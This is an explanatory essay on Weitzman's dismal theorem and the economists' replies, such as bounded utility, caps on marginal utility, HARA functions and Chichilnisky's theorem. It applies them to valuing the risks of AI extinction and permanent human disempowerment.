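# Bounded utility and value-of-life caps as answers to the dismal theorem, applied to AI extinction and disempowerment

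## What is the dismal theorem, and why might it apply to AI?

In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman published the dismal theorem, a result about the economics of catastrophic risk, with climate change as his main example. Economists usually decide how much to spend on guarding against a danger by multiplying the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results, which they call expected-utility analysis. Weitzman proved that, under assumptions common in economics, this sum is not finite when losses have no limit and the probabilities of the worst outcomes shrink too slowly. The value of protecting the future then grows without limit, even if disaster is very unlikely.

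Economists have argued since then over whether the infinity reflects something about catastrophes or only about the formulas. The argument matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers think advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. These losses would be as large as any Weitzman had in mind, and nobody has good data on how likely they are.

### Utility near zero

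Utility is a number for how well off a person is, or a society treated as a single person. It depends on consumption, meaning everything people use and enjoy. Weitzman measures consumption after subtracting the damage from the catastrophe, and he sets today's level at 1. Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. It falls as people get richer, since a meal matters more to a hungry person than to a fed one.

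The standard utility function in this literature has constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA:

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η), with marginal utility C^(−η)

Here C is consumption and η is the curvature of utility, or the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The higher η is, the faster marginal utility falls as consumption rises, and the faster it climbs as consumption collapses. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009), which contains the theorem, gives 2 as the plausible value of η. Utility is then −1/C.

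| Consumption (today = 1) | Utility, η = 2 | Marginal utility, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | −10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | −100 | 10,000 |
| approaching 0 | falls without limit | rises without limit |

The problem is confined to the bottom row, where consumption approaches zero. If η is 1 or more, utility falls to minus infinity and its slope rises to infinity. If η is between 0 and 1, utility stays finite but its slope still rises to infinity. The table shows nothing unusual at the consumption levels where economists normally use the function.

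### The price of a sure unit

Weitzman used one number to summarise how much uncertainty about the future should worry people now. It is the amount of present consumption a person would give up to get one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption. This amount is β × E[C^(−η)], where E means the probability-weighted average over all possible futures and β is a factor between 0 and 1 for impatience. Finance theorists call the quantity inside this average the stochastic discount factor.

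A guaranteed unit of future consumption is valuable because it also arrives in the bad futures, where it does the most good. Suppose that future consumption equals today's with 99% probability and falls to a tenth of today's with 1% probability. Ignoring impatience, and with η at 2, the guaranteed unit is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100, or about 2 units now. If the disaster leaves only a hundredth of today's consumption, the guaranteed unit is worth about 101. It is still worth about 101 if the disaster is a hundred times rarer (one in ten thousand) but leaves a tenth as much consumption (a thousandth of today's), because marginal utility in the disaster is then a hundred times higher. The value stays finite only if, for ever deeper disasters, probability falls faster than marginal utility rises.

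That is why the shape of the tail matters. Weitzman defines a distribution as fat-tailed when the probability of extreme outcomes approaches zero more slowly than exponentially. Power laws are the standard example. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a thin tail, and so does any distribution with hard limits at both ends.

Weitzman applies these definitions to the logarithm of future consumption, which he writes as Y. A drop of 2.3 in Y is a tenfold fall in consumption. Marginal utility in terms of Y is e^(−ηY), so it rises exponentially as Y falls. If Y follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, the price of the sure unit is exp(−δ − ημ + ½η²s²), where δ is the rate of impatience. This price is finite because the bell curve's tail falls faster than any exponential. Economists routinely use this formula and the interest-rate formula that follows from it.

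### How uncertainty about the scale breaks the formula

The formula takes s as known. Weitzman asked what happens when people must infer it from a limited record. In his climate example, s corresponds roughly to climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. He pooled 22 published studies, added a correction for feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost, and estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures unbelievably crude, but his argument does not depend on them.

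Weitzman considers an analyst who has n observations of Y and a prior on s of the form s^(−k). A larger k puts less weight on large values of s, so it represents stronger prior knowledge. He picks this family of priors because it does not depend on the units of measurement. The analyst updates on the data by Bayes' rule, but s remains uncertain, so the forecast for Y is an average of bell curves, some narrow and a few very wide, each weighted by the updated probability of its s.

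Averaging bell curves of different widths gives, in this case, a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same as a bell curve in the middle but has much fatter tails. Far out, its density falls only as a power of the distance, |y|^(−(n+k)). More data (larger n) and better prior knowledge (larger k) make the density fall faster, but for any finite n it still falls as a power.

Multiply this by marginal utility and the contribution of very bad futures to the price behaves like

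e^(η|y|) × |y|^(−(n+k))

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the sum over all futures is infinite. John Geweke had published an example of this kind in 2001, and Michael Schwarz had proved in 1999 that the fat tail appears whatever the original distribution looks like. According to *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, the economist Antony Millner's 2013 review of the dispute, Weitzman combined these results and worked out what they meant for climate policy.

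When the observed spread of Y is small, the product above stops falling and begins to climb at roughly |y| = (n+k)/η. With η at 2 and n+k at 20, the climb starts when consumption is e^(−10), or about one 22,000th, of today's level, which is less than a dollar a year for someone who now lives on $20,000. With n+k at 4, it starts at e^(−2), or 14% of today's consumption, a level at which people can and do live. In both cases the infinity comes from consumption levels near zero, but when knowledge is scarce, the price starts to grow well before consumption falls that far.

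Weitzman sets a floor on consumption so that the theorem's premises contain no infinity. The floor depends on a parameter λ, modelled on the value of a statistical life (the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their own risk of death). A larger λ means a lower floor and so a larger possible loss. The dismal theorem is that, for any given n and k, the price of a sure unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ grows. The same result holds for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption goes to zero, so the CRRA form is a convenience.

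If λ is fixed, the price converges to its correct finite value as data accumulate, but for any fixed amount of data, the price grows without limit as λ rises. So no amount of evidence lets an analyst ignore λ. When tails are thin, an analyst can ignore outcomes beyond some extreme cutoff and be confident of getting nearly the right answer, but when tails are fat, the answer depends on the cutoff.

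Weitzman knew that the infinity is easy to remove by bounding the utility function, truncating the distribution or choosing a prior that suppresses large values of s. He thought none of this helped, because the result would still be a very large number whose size depends on a cut-off nobody understands. He also warned against reading the theorem as advice to spend everything on prevention. Instead, he recommended that analysts simulate far worse outcomes than they usually do, study how fat the bad tail is, and admit to policymakers how uncertain their estimates are.

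### Two replies that leave the utility function alone

Millner sorts the critics into three groups. Some accept the mathematics but deny that it matters for choosing a policy. Others deny that the tails are fat. The rest object to the utility function. He concludes that the first two groups are right about Weitzman's original, simplified model, but that modest extensions of the model bring the problem back. He finds the objections to the utility function sound. Bounded utility and value-of-life caps belong to this third group, which the following sections cover.

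Weitzman's infinite price applies to the first tiny unit of guaranteed consumption. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and separately Larry Karp, pointed out that this does not imply an infinite budget. *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty* (Horowitz and Lange 2014) shows that where the price is the right tool, the best policy devotes only a finite amount of resources to protection.

If a society can move an amount a of consumption into the future with certainty, future consumption cannot fall below a, and marginal utility at a is large but finite. The gain from each further unit therefore drops quickly, while society loses more utility with each unit it gives up as present consumption falls. The best amount to set aside is where this gain and loss are equal, which is somewhere between nothing and everything. For example, suppose future consumption has a 99% chance of staying at today's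 level and a 1% chance of falling to zero, with η at 2 and no impatience. The first guaranteed unit is then infinitely valuable, yet the best amount to set aside is about 13% of present consumption.

Karp (2009), in *Sacrifice, Discounting and Climate Policy*, rejected the claim that catastrophic risk overwhelms discounting. Millner reports that Karp found, in a simple two-outcome example, that the best transfer is about as sensitive to the rate of impatience as to the probability of catastrophe.

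Millner's answer is that the whole argument rests on the guarantee. Cutting emissions does not put a sealed store of consumption into the future. It makes very bad outcomes somewhat less likely, and carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that catastrophe remains conceivable under a wide range of policies. He therefore rebuilt the problem so that spending changes the probabilities instead. Let the chance of extreme warming T fall as T^(−g), and let consumption at high temperatures fall as T^(−γ). With CRRA utility and η above 1, expected welfare is finite only if

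g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

He then takes g = 2 from a widely cited model of climate sensitivity and γ = 2 from DICE, William Nordhaus's climate-economy model. With these values, welfare is finite only if η is below 1.5, and Weitzman's value is 2. With Weitzman's later, steeper damage estimate (γ of about 6.7), η would have to be below 1.15. Total willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption a society would give up to remove the risk, is finite if enough spending on abatement can push g over the threshold. If no amount of spending can, the infinity affects the choice of policy as well as the price of the first unit.

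Millner's answer is stronger for AI. A guaranteed store of consumption helps only survivors, and extinction leaves none. AI safety spending can make the worst outcome less likely, but it can't guarantee anyone a minimum level of consumption if that outcome happens. The reply from Horowitz, Lange and Karp depends on this kind of insurance, which is impossible against human extinction.

**The tails may be thin.** Weitzman's fat tail comes from his choice of prior for s. Millner notes that the principle of maximum entropy, another respected way to represent ignorance, leads to an exponential prior and a thin-tailed forecast. He also sees no good reason to assume that consumption growth has the kind of scale parameter Weitzman used. He largely agrees with the critics on these points.

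Other critics appeal to physics. Christopher Costello and co-authors argued in 2010 that the theorem no longer applies if warming has an upper limit, and Millner gives a mechanism that would produce one. Climate sensitivity describes the temperature the planet eventually reaches, and the time it takes to get there grows with the square of the sensitivity. In a simple model with these properties, warming at any given date has a limit that depends on the date, however high the sensitivity is.

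Millner accepts that temperatures may be bounded but denies that this bounds the loss. The critics used damage formulas in which some consumption always survives. He points out that under these formulas, people would still be consuming something when the average temperature passed the boiling point of blood. If consumption instead reaches zero at some high but finite temperature, any positive probability of reaching that temperature makes expected welfare infinitely bad under a CRRA utility function with η of 1 or more, even if the distribution has no fat tail.

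Weitzman's own reply, *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* (2009), drops the usual assumption that warming shrinks consumption by some percentage. It instead subtracts the harm directly from welfare, as one might for lost health or lost species that money cannot replace. This makes a large difference in a growing economy. In his example, with consumption growing at 2% a year, people today would pay 0.4% of their consumption to avoid 4°C of warming in 150 years under the usual assumption, and 7.5% under the alternative. He also shows that if the right discount rate has even an infinitesimal chance of being close to zero, the expected loss can grow without limit, although temperature has a finite spread at every date. Millner thinks the point doesn't need this much mathematics, since it takes little to get the same result from zero consumption.

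### From climate to AI

In his 2009 paper, Weitzman listed "maybe half a dozen or so" nightmare scenarios that might be comparable to climate change at their worst: biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets (a hypothetical form of matter that some people feared particle accelerators might create), pandemics, "runaway computer systems" and nuclear proliferation. He allowed that each might deserve its own application of the theorem. But he judged climate change the most worrying, and admitted that this was perhaps little more than intuition.

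He defended the judgment with two comparisons, both of which depend on how much people know (the n and k of his model). For genetically modified crops, he saw a good prior reason to expect limited harm, because natural selection has already tested countless mutations over millions of years and traits that suit farmers are unlikely to outcompete wild plants. For asteroids, there is a long record of orbits and past impacts, so the probability is known to be very low. He put the chance of a climate cataclysm in the next two centuries at roughly 10,000 times the chance of a large asteroid strike. Climate change had neither a reassuring prior argument nor a useful record, because nobody has added this much greenhouse gas to the atmosphere this fast before.

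Weitzman did not apply the same test to computer systems, but under it they look much more like climate change than like asteroids. There is no record of what happens when machines outperform people at nearly everything and act with wide freedom, and experience with weaker systems may be a poor guide. There is also no argument, like the one from natural selection, that most experts accept as limiting the damage. By his criterion, this is a case of low n and low k.

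One objection is that the criterion would then have us spend more on insurance against a danger the less we know about it, so almost any frightening story would qualify. Weitzman partly accepted this, holding that, other things being equal, a risk is harder to ignore when its tail probabilities are more uncertain. But he also wanted to judge case by case how far the theorem applies, and for climate he based his tail estimate on 22 published studies. The equivalent figures for AI come from individual experts' judgments and surveys of experts, which are weaker evidence.

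Economists have nevertheless begun to connect the dismal theorem to AI. In May 2023, the introduction to a talk by the Stanford economist Chad Jones at Markus' Academy, a Princeton online lecture series, compared AI risk to climate risk because both have fat tails, and pointed to Weitzman's work. This was a passing remark, and the published summary of the talk contains no estimate of a tail. Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, made the link more carefully in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). He noted that Jones's estimates of how much to spend on reducing AI risk echo the dismal theorem but do not depend on it.

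Leigh's caution seems right, and "fat-tailed" is a loose description of the AI case. Weitzman's tail is a continuum of worse and worse outcomes, each rarer than the last. People who worry about extinction from AI usually have in mind a single outcome with a single probability, such as 1% or 10%. If that outcome is modelled as zero consumption, as a mechanical use of CRRA utility would do, Millner's condition applies and the expected loss is infinite even without a fat tail. So whether the probabilities of AI disasters follow a power law matters less than it did for climate. The result depends far more on the utility assigned to extinction, and on whether zero consumption is a sensible way to describe a world with nobody in it. Millner calls it absurd to let consumption fall to zero without letting the population change.

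### Extinction and permanent disempowerment

Extinction here means the death of all humans, so that no one is left to consume. In Leigh's lecture, welfare is the discounted sum of utility over time, with each moment's utility multiplied by a survival term that equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. In a depression or a war, consumption drops and then recovers. In extinction, the survival term goes to 0 and stays there, so every later moment adds zero to the sum. This differs from Weitzman's treatment, in which a living person has nothing to eat and infinitely negative utility.

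Permanent disempowerment means that humans lose control over the future for good, though they may go on living. AI systems, or a few people in command of them, might make all the important decisions, and no one else could reverse this. This could happen gradually. The online essay *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* discusses gradual disempowerment as well as human extinction, which it describes as a possible worst case.

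Leigh's definition could cover disempowerment, because he would count a catastrophe short of extinction in the same category if it permanently ruled out recovery. But his formula does not automatically capture it, because people survive and the survival term stays at 1. Their consumption might fall to subsistence, or it might rise above today's level if the machines are productive and their owners generous. If it rises, a model that measures welfare by consumption alone shows a gain.

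## How does putting a bound on utility remove the infinity?

The infinity in the dismal theorem comes from how CRRA utility behaves as consumption approaches zero, so the most direct reply to Weitzman is to use a function that behaves differently there. Economists have proposed several such functions, and they use the term "bounded utility" loosely for three properties that have different effects.

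### Three different bounds

If utility is bounded below, even zero consumption gives a finite level of utility. If marginal utility is bounded, the slope of the utility function is finite at zero consumption, so a little extra food is worth a great deal to a starving person but not infinitely much. If utility is bounded above, no amount of consumption can raise it past a certain level.

CRRA utility is bounded below but not above when η is less than 1, bounded above but not below when η is greater than 1, and unbounded in both directions when η equals 1, where it is the logarithm. Marginal utility is unbounded for any positive η, because it goes to infinity as consumption approaches zero.

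A floor on utility makes expected welfare finite, but the price of a sure unit of future consumption can still be infinite. If η is 0.5, utility is 2√C. With today's consumption set to 1, losing everything lowers utility from 2 to 0. Marginal utility today is 1, so the loss is equivalent to only twice today's consumption. But the slope of 2√C is infinite at zero, so the price of a sure unit is infinite if there is any chance of consuming nothing.

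If the slope of the utility function has a finite maximum, the price of a sure unit of consumption is finite, because that price is an average of slopes and an average can't exceed its largest term. Utility also has a lower bound, because the fall in utility from today's consumption to zero can't exceed today's consumption multiplied by the steepest slope.

An upper bound on utility does not remove Weitzman's infinity. His own value of η, 2, gives a utility function with an upper bound of zero, and the price is still infinite. An upper bound matters for AI because it limits how good a prosperous future could be for each person, and therefore part of what extinction would take away. It does not limit the number of people in that future, so the total loss may still be enormous.

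The lower bound on utility matters most for extinction. No one would survive to receive a sure unit of consumption, so the price of that unit matters less than how far utility falls.

### A problem older than the dismal theorem

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 coins for heads on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds 1 coin to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite, yet no sensible person would pay a fortune to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed valuing the prizes with logarithmic utility, which makes the expected utility finite.

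Karl Menger showed in 1934 that this answer depends on the list of prizes, because expected logarithmic utility is also infinite if the prizes grow fast enough. As Millner reports, Menger proved that some version of the paradox exists for every unbounded utility function, so only a bounded function can rank all possible gambles.

The same construction works downwards. Suppose consumption falls to 1/2 with probability 1/2, to 1/4 with probability 1/4, to 1/8 with probability 1/8, and so on. If η is 2, utility at these levels is −2, −4, −8 and so on. Each possibility contributes −1 to expected utility, so expected utility is minus infinity.

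In 1974 the economist Kenneth Arrow found a weaker requirement than bounded utility for gambles whose average payoff is finite. Expected utility is finite for all of them if utility has a floor and rises with consumption at a declining rate. Utility needs no ceiling because a function with a declining slope lies below some straight line, so when the average payoff is finite, good outcomes can add only a finite amount to expected utility. Utility's slope at zero consumption can be infinite. Among CRRA functions, only those with η below 1 qualify. Millner applies the same reasoning to marginal utility and finds that the price of a sure unit of consumption is finite for all these gambles if the slope at zero is finite.

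John Geweke's 2001 examples, on which Weitzman built, showed that when the analyst has to learn the mean and variance of a lognormal distribution from data, expected CRRA utility is finite only if η is exactly 1. Arrow returned to the subject in 2009, and by Millner's account he and William Nordhaus both concluded that the theorem uses CRRA utility outside the range where it is useful.

### Nordhaus on the theorem's conditions

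Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. His fuller treatment, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), gives two of these conditions. Utility must fall without limit, or its slope must become infinite, as consumption approaches zero, and the probability tail must shrink more slowly than marginal utility rises. Ordinary risk aversion implies neither condition. He found the condition on utility unrealistic, since a society with such preferences would pay trillions to deflect an asteroid however unlikely the impact.

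Nordhaus gives the example of building rules near an earthquake fault. Suppose planners consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, and decide to keep buildings 100 metres from the fault. They then include rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the distance hardly changes, the tail is irrelevant. If it changes but eventually converges, Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. Under strong tail dominance, the dismal theorem's case, the distance keeps growing (200 metres, 400, 1,000) and no best policy exists. With bounded utility, tail dominance is weak at worst, but the distance may converge only after the planners have included extremely rare earthquakes.

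He also tested the condition on probabilities against output data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, examining declines over ten-year periods. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of cases and by more than half in 1.1%. He then fitted a Pareto distribution, a power law in which a smaller exponent means a fatter tail. The exponent was 4.2 for all the disasters and about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, for declines of more than 70%. Using 3 as a round figure for the exponent, he calculated that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists usually find.

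That calculation seems too optimistic. Nordhaus puts the threshold for η at one plus the exponent, which is right if the exponent describes the density of low consumption levels. But he estimated his exponents from the cumulative distribution, so the threshold should be the exponent itself. This lowers the threshold for the worst collapses in his data to about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, which is close to Weitzman's η of 2. Weitzman's tail is also fatter than any of these, because it is a power law in the logarithm of consumption, which makes the price infinite for every positive η. Nordhaus's data also come from single countries, which could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid, so they are weak evidence about a disaster that strikes everyone at once.

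Nordhaus thought that no example of a dismal case had turned up so far, but he did not claim to have ruled one out. His list of events that might deserve attention includes financial meltdowns, asteroids and "robotic enslavement", which would be a form of permanent disempowerment. The published article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), concludes that there is no universal rule for when economists should apply benefit–cost analysis.

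### A cap on marginal utility

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, accepts in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010) that the tails might be fat, but he rejects infinite marginal utility. He reasons that marginal utility should be very large near zero consumption, since consuming nothing usually means death, but that "very large" is quite different from infinite. He compares CRRA utility to a fat-tailed distribution because the tail of each affects the answer, and he says economists should examine both.

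In Pindyck's deliberately simple model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption from 1 to 1/(1+T), so 10°C destroys 91% of consumption, compared with 19% in Nordhaus's DICE model. With η at 2, marginal utility is (1+T)². Pindyck compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution for T with a fat-tailed Pareto distribution, both chosen to give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. Without discounting for impatience, the price of a sure unit of future consumption is 13 under the exponential distribution and infinite under the Pareto.

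He then assumes that marginal utility stops rising at some temperature, though it may jump at that point to allow for deaths or the loss of future generations. For illustration, he sets the cut-off at 15°C, where consumption has fallen by 94% and marginal utility has reached 256. He doubles marginal utility to 512 to represent the jump. His formulas give a price of about 13 with the thin tail and 23 with the fat one.

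The cap's height matters much more when the tail is fat. If marginal utility simply stays flat after the cut-off, with no jump, the same formulas give these prices:

| Cap on marginal utility (today = 1) | Consumption at the cut-off | Price, thin tail | Price, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | a tenth of today's | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 10,000 | a hundredth | 13.0 | 63 |
| 1,000,000 | a thousandth | 13.0 | 298 |
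| none | – | 13.0 | infinite |

In the top row, the thin tail gives the higher price because the exponential distribution puts more probability on moderately bad warming of 3 or 4°C, and with a low cap this outweighs the extremes. One of Pindyck's main points is that a fat tail doesn't automatically justify more spending than a thin one. Further down, the thin-tailed price has settled at 13, while the fat-tailed price grows about tenfold for every thousandfold increase in the cap. The cap removes the infinity, but the analyst now has to know whether the cap is 100 or a million.

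Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013), in *Economics meets statistics*, identify the utility functions that avoid the problem for every distribution of outcomes. Expected utility is always finite only if utility has both a floor and a ceiling. Whether the price of a sure unit is finite depends on absolute risk aversion, −U″/U′, which is the proportional rate at which the slope of utility falls. Under common assumptions about how risk aversion changes with wealth, the price is finite for every distribution if and only if the area under the absolute-risk-aversion curve near zero is finite. That area is the logarithm of the slope at zero minus the logarithm of the slope a little further along, so this amounts to Pindyck's condition that the slope at zero is finite. For CRRA utility the curve is η/C, and the area under it is infinite.

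They built a two-period climate-economy model based on DICE and tried several utility functions in it. Their preferred one, which they call Pareto utility, is

U(x) = 1 − (a/(a + x))^k

with k at 1.5 and a at 0.02. They chose these values to match CRRA utility with η at 2 around present consumption, which is about 0.08 in their units. This function has a floor, a ceiling and a finite slope at zero, and it implies that marginal utility at zero consumption is about 56 times today's.

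In Ikefuji and colleagues' model, the best policy cuts emissions by 9.1% in the first decade when shocks to the economy follow a bell curve. When the shocks follow a fatter-tailed Student-t distribution, a catastrophe that leaves half the world in extreme poverty becomes about 43,000 times more likely, rising from 5 in 10 billion to 2 in 100,000. Expected welfare then no longer exists with CRRA utility, but with Pareto utility the best policy still cuts emissions by 9.1%. Raising k from 1.5 to 2 has a larger effect, increasing the cut to 11.9%. They conclude that, contrary to Weitzman's claim, policymakers can get stable advice about catastrophic risks.

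The stability depends on how rare the catastrophe is. A sure unit is worth about 1 in normal times, and a catastrophe with a probability of 2 in 100,000 and a marginal utility of at most 56 adds at most about 0.001 to its price. A catastrophe with survivors and a probability of 10%, a figure people discuss for AI, could add as much as 5.6. The cap would still keep the price finite, but the catastrophe could account for most of it.

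### A smooth alternative: HARA utility

Pindyck's cap puts a kink or a jump in the utility function, and so does the value-of-life cut-off in Weitzman's model. Millner prefers a smooth function from finance, harmonic absolute risk aversion, or HARA. For η above 1, and leaving out a constant that only sets the scale, it is

U(c) = −(ν + c/η)^(1−η)

When ν is zero, this is CRRA utility. When ν is positive, utility and its slope are both finite at zero consumption, because the term in brackets never falls below ν. Relative risk aversion is then c/(ν + c/η), which is zero at zero consumption and rises towards η as consumption grows.

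Millner tests the function on an extremely fat-tailed case. He sets η at 4 and lets the logarithm of future consumption follow a Cauchy distribution. A standard Cauchy distribution gives about a 6% chance that consumption ends up below 1/250 of today's level. The price of a sure unit of future consumption changes by a factor of about 10^8 between ν = 0.001 and ν = 1. For ν above 1, the price stays at around 1. Millner therefore suggests that HARA utility with ν above 1 might be a good replacement for CRRA when risks are fat-tailed.

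That suggestion has consequences for ordinary risks, which follow from his formulas with η at 4:

| ν | Relative risk aversion at today's consumption | Marginal utility at zero (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.98 | 4 billion |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 150 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

With ν at 1, someone who has nothing values an extra unit of consumption only 2.4 times as much as someone with today's average consumption, which is hard to believe. Risk aversion at today's consumption is below 1 whenever ν is 1 or more, whatever the value of η, so Millner's preferred range excludes Weitzman's value of 2. A function can have both risk aversion of 2 today and a modest cap, as the row with ν at 0.25 shows, but such a function is not close to CRRA utility with η at 4, even at ordinary consumption levels.

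### Are the bounds arbitrary?

In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) repeats his 2009 objection to such repairs. He calls the infinity a "side show" that had diverted attention from the real problem, the results' lack of robustness. However analysts remove the infinity, society's willingness to pay may depend heavily on obscure details of the method they use.

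Weitzman offered a rough calculation as evidence of how hard it is to find a reliable upper bound. Americans' behaviour implied a value of a statistical life of about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. If there is a 1 in 20 chance of warming so severe that it amounts to the death of humanity, each person should be willing to pay about ten years of income to avoid it. Weitzman added that the long delay before such warming should lower this figure, that the death of everyone rather than one person should raise it, perhaps considerably, and that the calculation was easy to criticise.

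Weitzman also argued that policymakers should not split the difference when there is disagreement about the tail. If a policymaker gives equal weight to a fat-tailed model and a thin-tailed one, the best policy should lean towards the fat-tailed conclusion, because mistakes in that direction do much less harm. He compared this to a homeowner whose two advisers disagree about fire insurance. In Pindyck's example with bounded utility, a cap of a million gives prices of 13 and 298 under the two models, which average about 155. With a cap of 100, the prices are nearly equal, so Weitzman's argument has almost no force.

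Millner replies that a bounded function need not give a large price. His HARA function with ν above 1 gives a price of around 1 even for a Cauchy distribution. He argues that bounds look arbitrary only to people who treat CRRA utility as the normal case, and that economists adopted CRRA largely because it is easy to work with. The axioms of expected utility theory don't specify a utility function, so if CRRA doesn't represent how people feel about catastrophe, economists should replace it with a function that does.

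This is a good answer to Weitzman's 2009 claim that bounding utility only replaces infinity with an arbitrarily large number. CRRA utility at a thousandth of today's consumption is an extrapolation too, and it has no better claim to be the default than a bounded function. But the reply leaves open how anyone would choose the bound, and data on ordinary choices can't settle it. Consider three HARA functions that all have relative risk aversion of exactly 2 at today's consumption:

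- With η at 4 and ν at 0.25, marginal utility at zero is 16 times today's.
- With η at 2.1 and ν at 0.024, it is about 600 times today's.
- With η at 2.01 and ν at 0.0025, it is about 43,000 times today's.

Evidence from poorer people would help a little. At half of today's consumption, relative risk aversion is 1.3 for the function with the lowest cap and 1.9 and 2.0 for the others. A careful study might distinguish 1.3 from 2.0 but could hardly distinguish 1.9 from 2.0, even though the caps of those two functions differ by a factor of about 70. So Millner's reply defeats Weitzman's stronger 2009 claim but not his 2011 objection.

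### How rare must an event be before it stops mattering?

Millner's second reply doesn't depend on the size of the bound. Policymakers need to rank policies, and they may be able to do this without knowing the exact value of each one. He relies on a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky. Suppose that utility has both a floor and a ceiling and that an analyst prefers policy X to policy Y. Then there is some probability ε such that the analyst will still prefer X after any change to the outcomes of both policies within a set of events whose total probability is below ε. Millner concludes that the dismal theorem poses no problem for choosing between policies, even if the floor is extremely low.

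Chichilnisky's *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (2000) treats the same property as a defect. She argued that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the usual foundation of expected utility theory, are not appropriate for rare events with major irreversible consequences. Her encyclopedia entry *Catastrophical Risk* (2002) proposes replacement axioms that require sensitivity to both rare and frequent events, and suggests that people reason about catastrophes this way.

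With unbounded utility, a tiny probability of an enormous loss can outweigh any sure, moderate loss. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Bounded utility prevents it, so some probabilities must be too small to affect a given choice. The practical question is how small those probabilities are.

The calculation is short. Let B be the range of utility, from the worst possible outcome to the best, and let Δ be the gap in expected utility between the two policies. Changing the outcomes in an event with probability p moves each policy's expected utility by at most p × B. In the worst case the better policy loses this much and the other gains it, so the gap narrows by 2pB. The ranking is certain to survive only if

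p < Δ/(2B)

If Δ is 0.01 and B is 100, the threshold is 0.00005, or 5 in 100,000. Below it, the rare events can't change the ranking of the policies, whatever they involve. Above it, whether they do depends on how bad they are and how much each policy affects them.

The probability that bounded utility allows people to ignore therefore depends on how much the two policies differ and how low the floor is. If the policies are closer, with Δ at 0.0001, the threshold falls to 5 in 10 million. A lower floor also reduces the threshold, because it makes B larger. In Millner's HARA function with η at 4, when utility is scaled so that a unit of today's consumption is worth 1 and the policies differ by 1% of today's consumption, the threshold is about 1 in 4,000 with ν at 0.1. With ν at 0.001, it is about 1 in a billion. Millner is right that the theorem holds however low the floor is, but a low enough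 floor makes the threshold too small to be useful.

The theorem also applies to a choice between two given policies, while governments often choose how much to spend. The difference between spending $10 billion and $10.01 billion is very small, and the threshold falls to zero as the options get closer. Even very rare catastrophes can then affect the best amount to spend, though the effect may be slight if utility is bounded. An analyst also cannot dismiss catastrophes one at a time, because a hundred separate dangers, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, have a combined probability of about 1 in 1,000, well above the threshold in the example.

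People who worry about AI usually discuss probabilities far above these thresholds. If someone puts the chance of extinction at 1%, Chichilnisky's theorem gives no reason to ignore it unless the policies differ greatly in value or the range of utility is narrow. The value of a safety measure depends on how much it reduces this chance. If extinction is 100 units worse than survival, a measure that lowers its probability by 1 in 10,000 is worth 0.01, the same as the gap in the example. An analyst who ignored effects of this size could easily choose the wrong policy.

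### When everyone's utility is bounded and society's is not

So far the utility function has belonged to one person, or to a society that the analyst treats as one person. A government has to combine the preferences of people who differ, and Millner shows that this can bring the infinity back. In his example everyone consumes the same amount c in every possible future, but each person has a different utility function:

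U(c; φ) = −(v + c)^(−φ)

Here v is a small positive number that everyone shares, and φ measures how strongly a person fears low consumption. Each of these functions has a floor, a ceiling and a finite slope at zero. Millner lets φ vary across the population according to a gamma distribution, which has a thin tail. The government adds up everyone's expected utility, following an argument by the economist John Harsanyi.

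The total is minus infinity whenever there is a positive probability that consumption will fall below

exp(−mean/variance) − v

where the mean and variance are those of φ. This level is above zero if v is small enough and people differ enough. For example, if v is 0.1 and the mean and variance are both 1, the level is 0.27. Society would then treat a fall to 27% of today's consumption as infinitely bad, although it is a finite loss for every single member. A person with φ at 1 has a utility of about −0.9 today and −10 at zero consumption.

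As in the dismal theorem, disutility grows faster than its probability shrinks, so the total is infinite. With these numbers, the share of people with a given φ falls in proportion to e^(−φ). If consumption falls to 0.2, a person's disutility is 0.3^(−φ), or about 3.3^φ, which grows faster than e^φ. More fearful groups, those with higher φ, therefore add more to the total, although fewer than 1 in 22,000 people have φ above 10. The example doesn't need any fat-tailed distribution.

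Millner concludes that when a catastrophe would hit everyone together, society's evaluation can depend mainly on its most risk-averse members, however few they are. People can spread independent risks so that each person bears only a little, but they can't spread a risk that strikes everyone at once, and extinction is the extreme case. He therefore warns against inferring society's willingness to pay from the behaviour of a small sample, which will probably contain none of the most risk-averse people.

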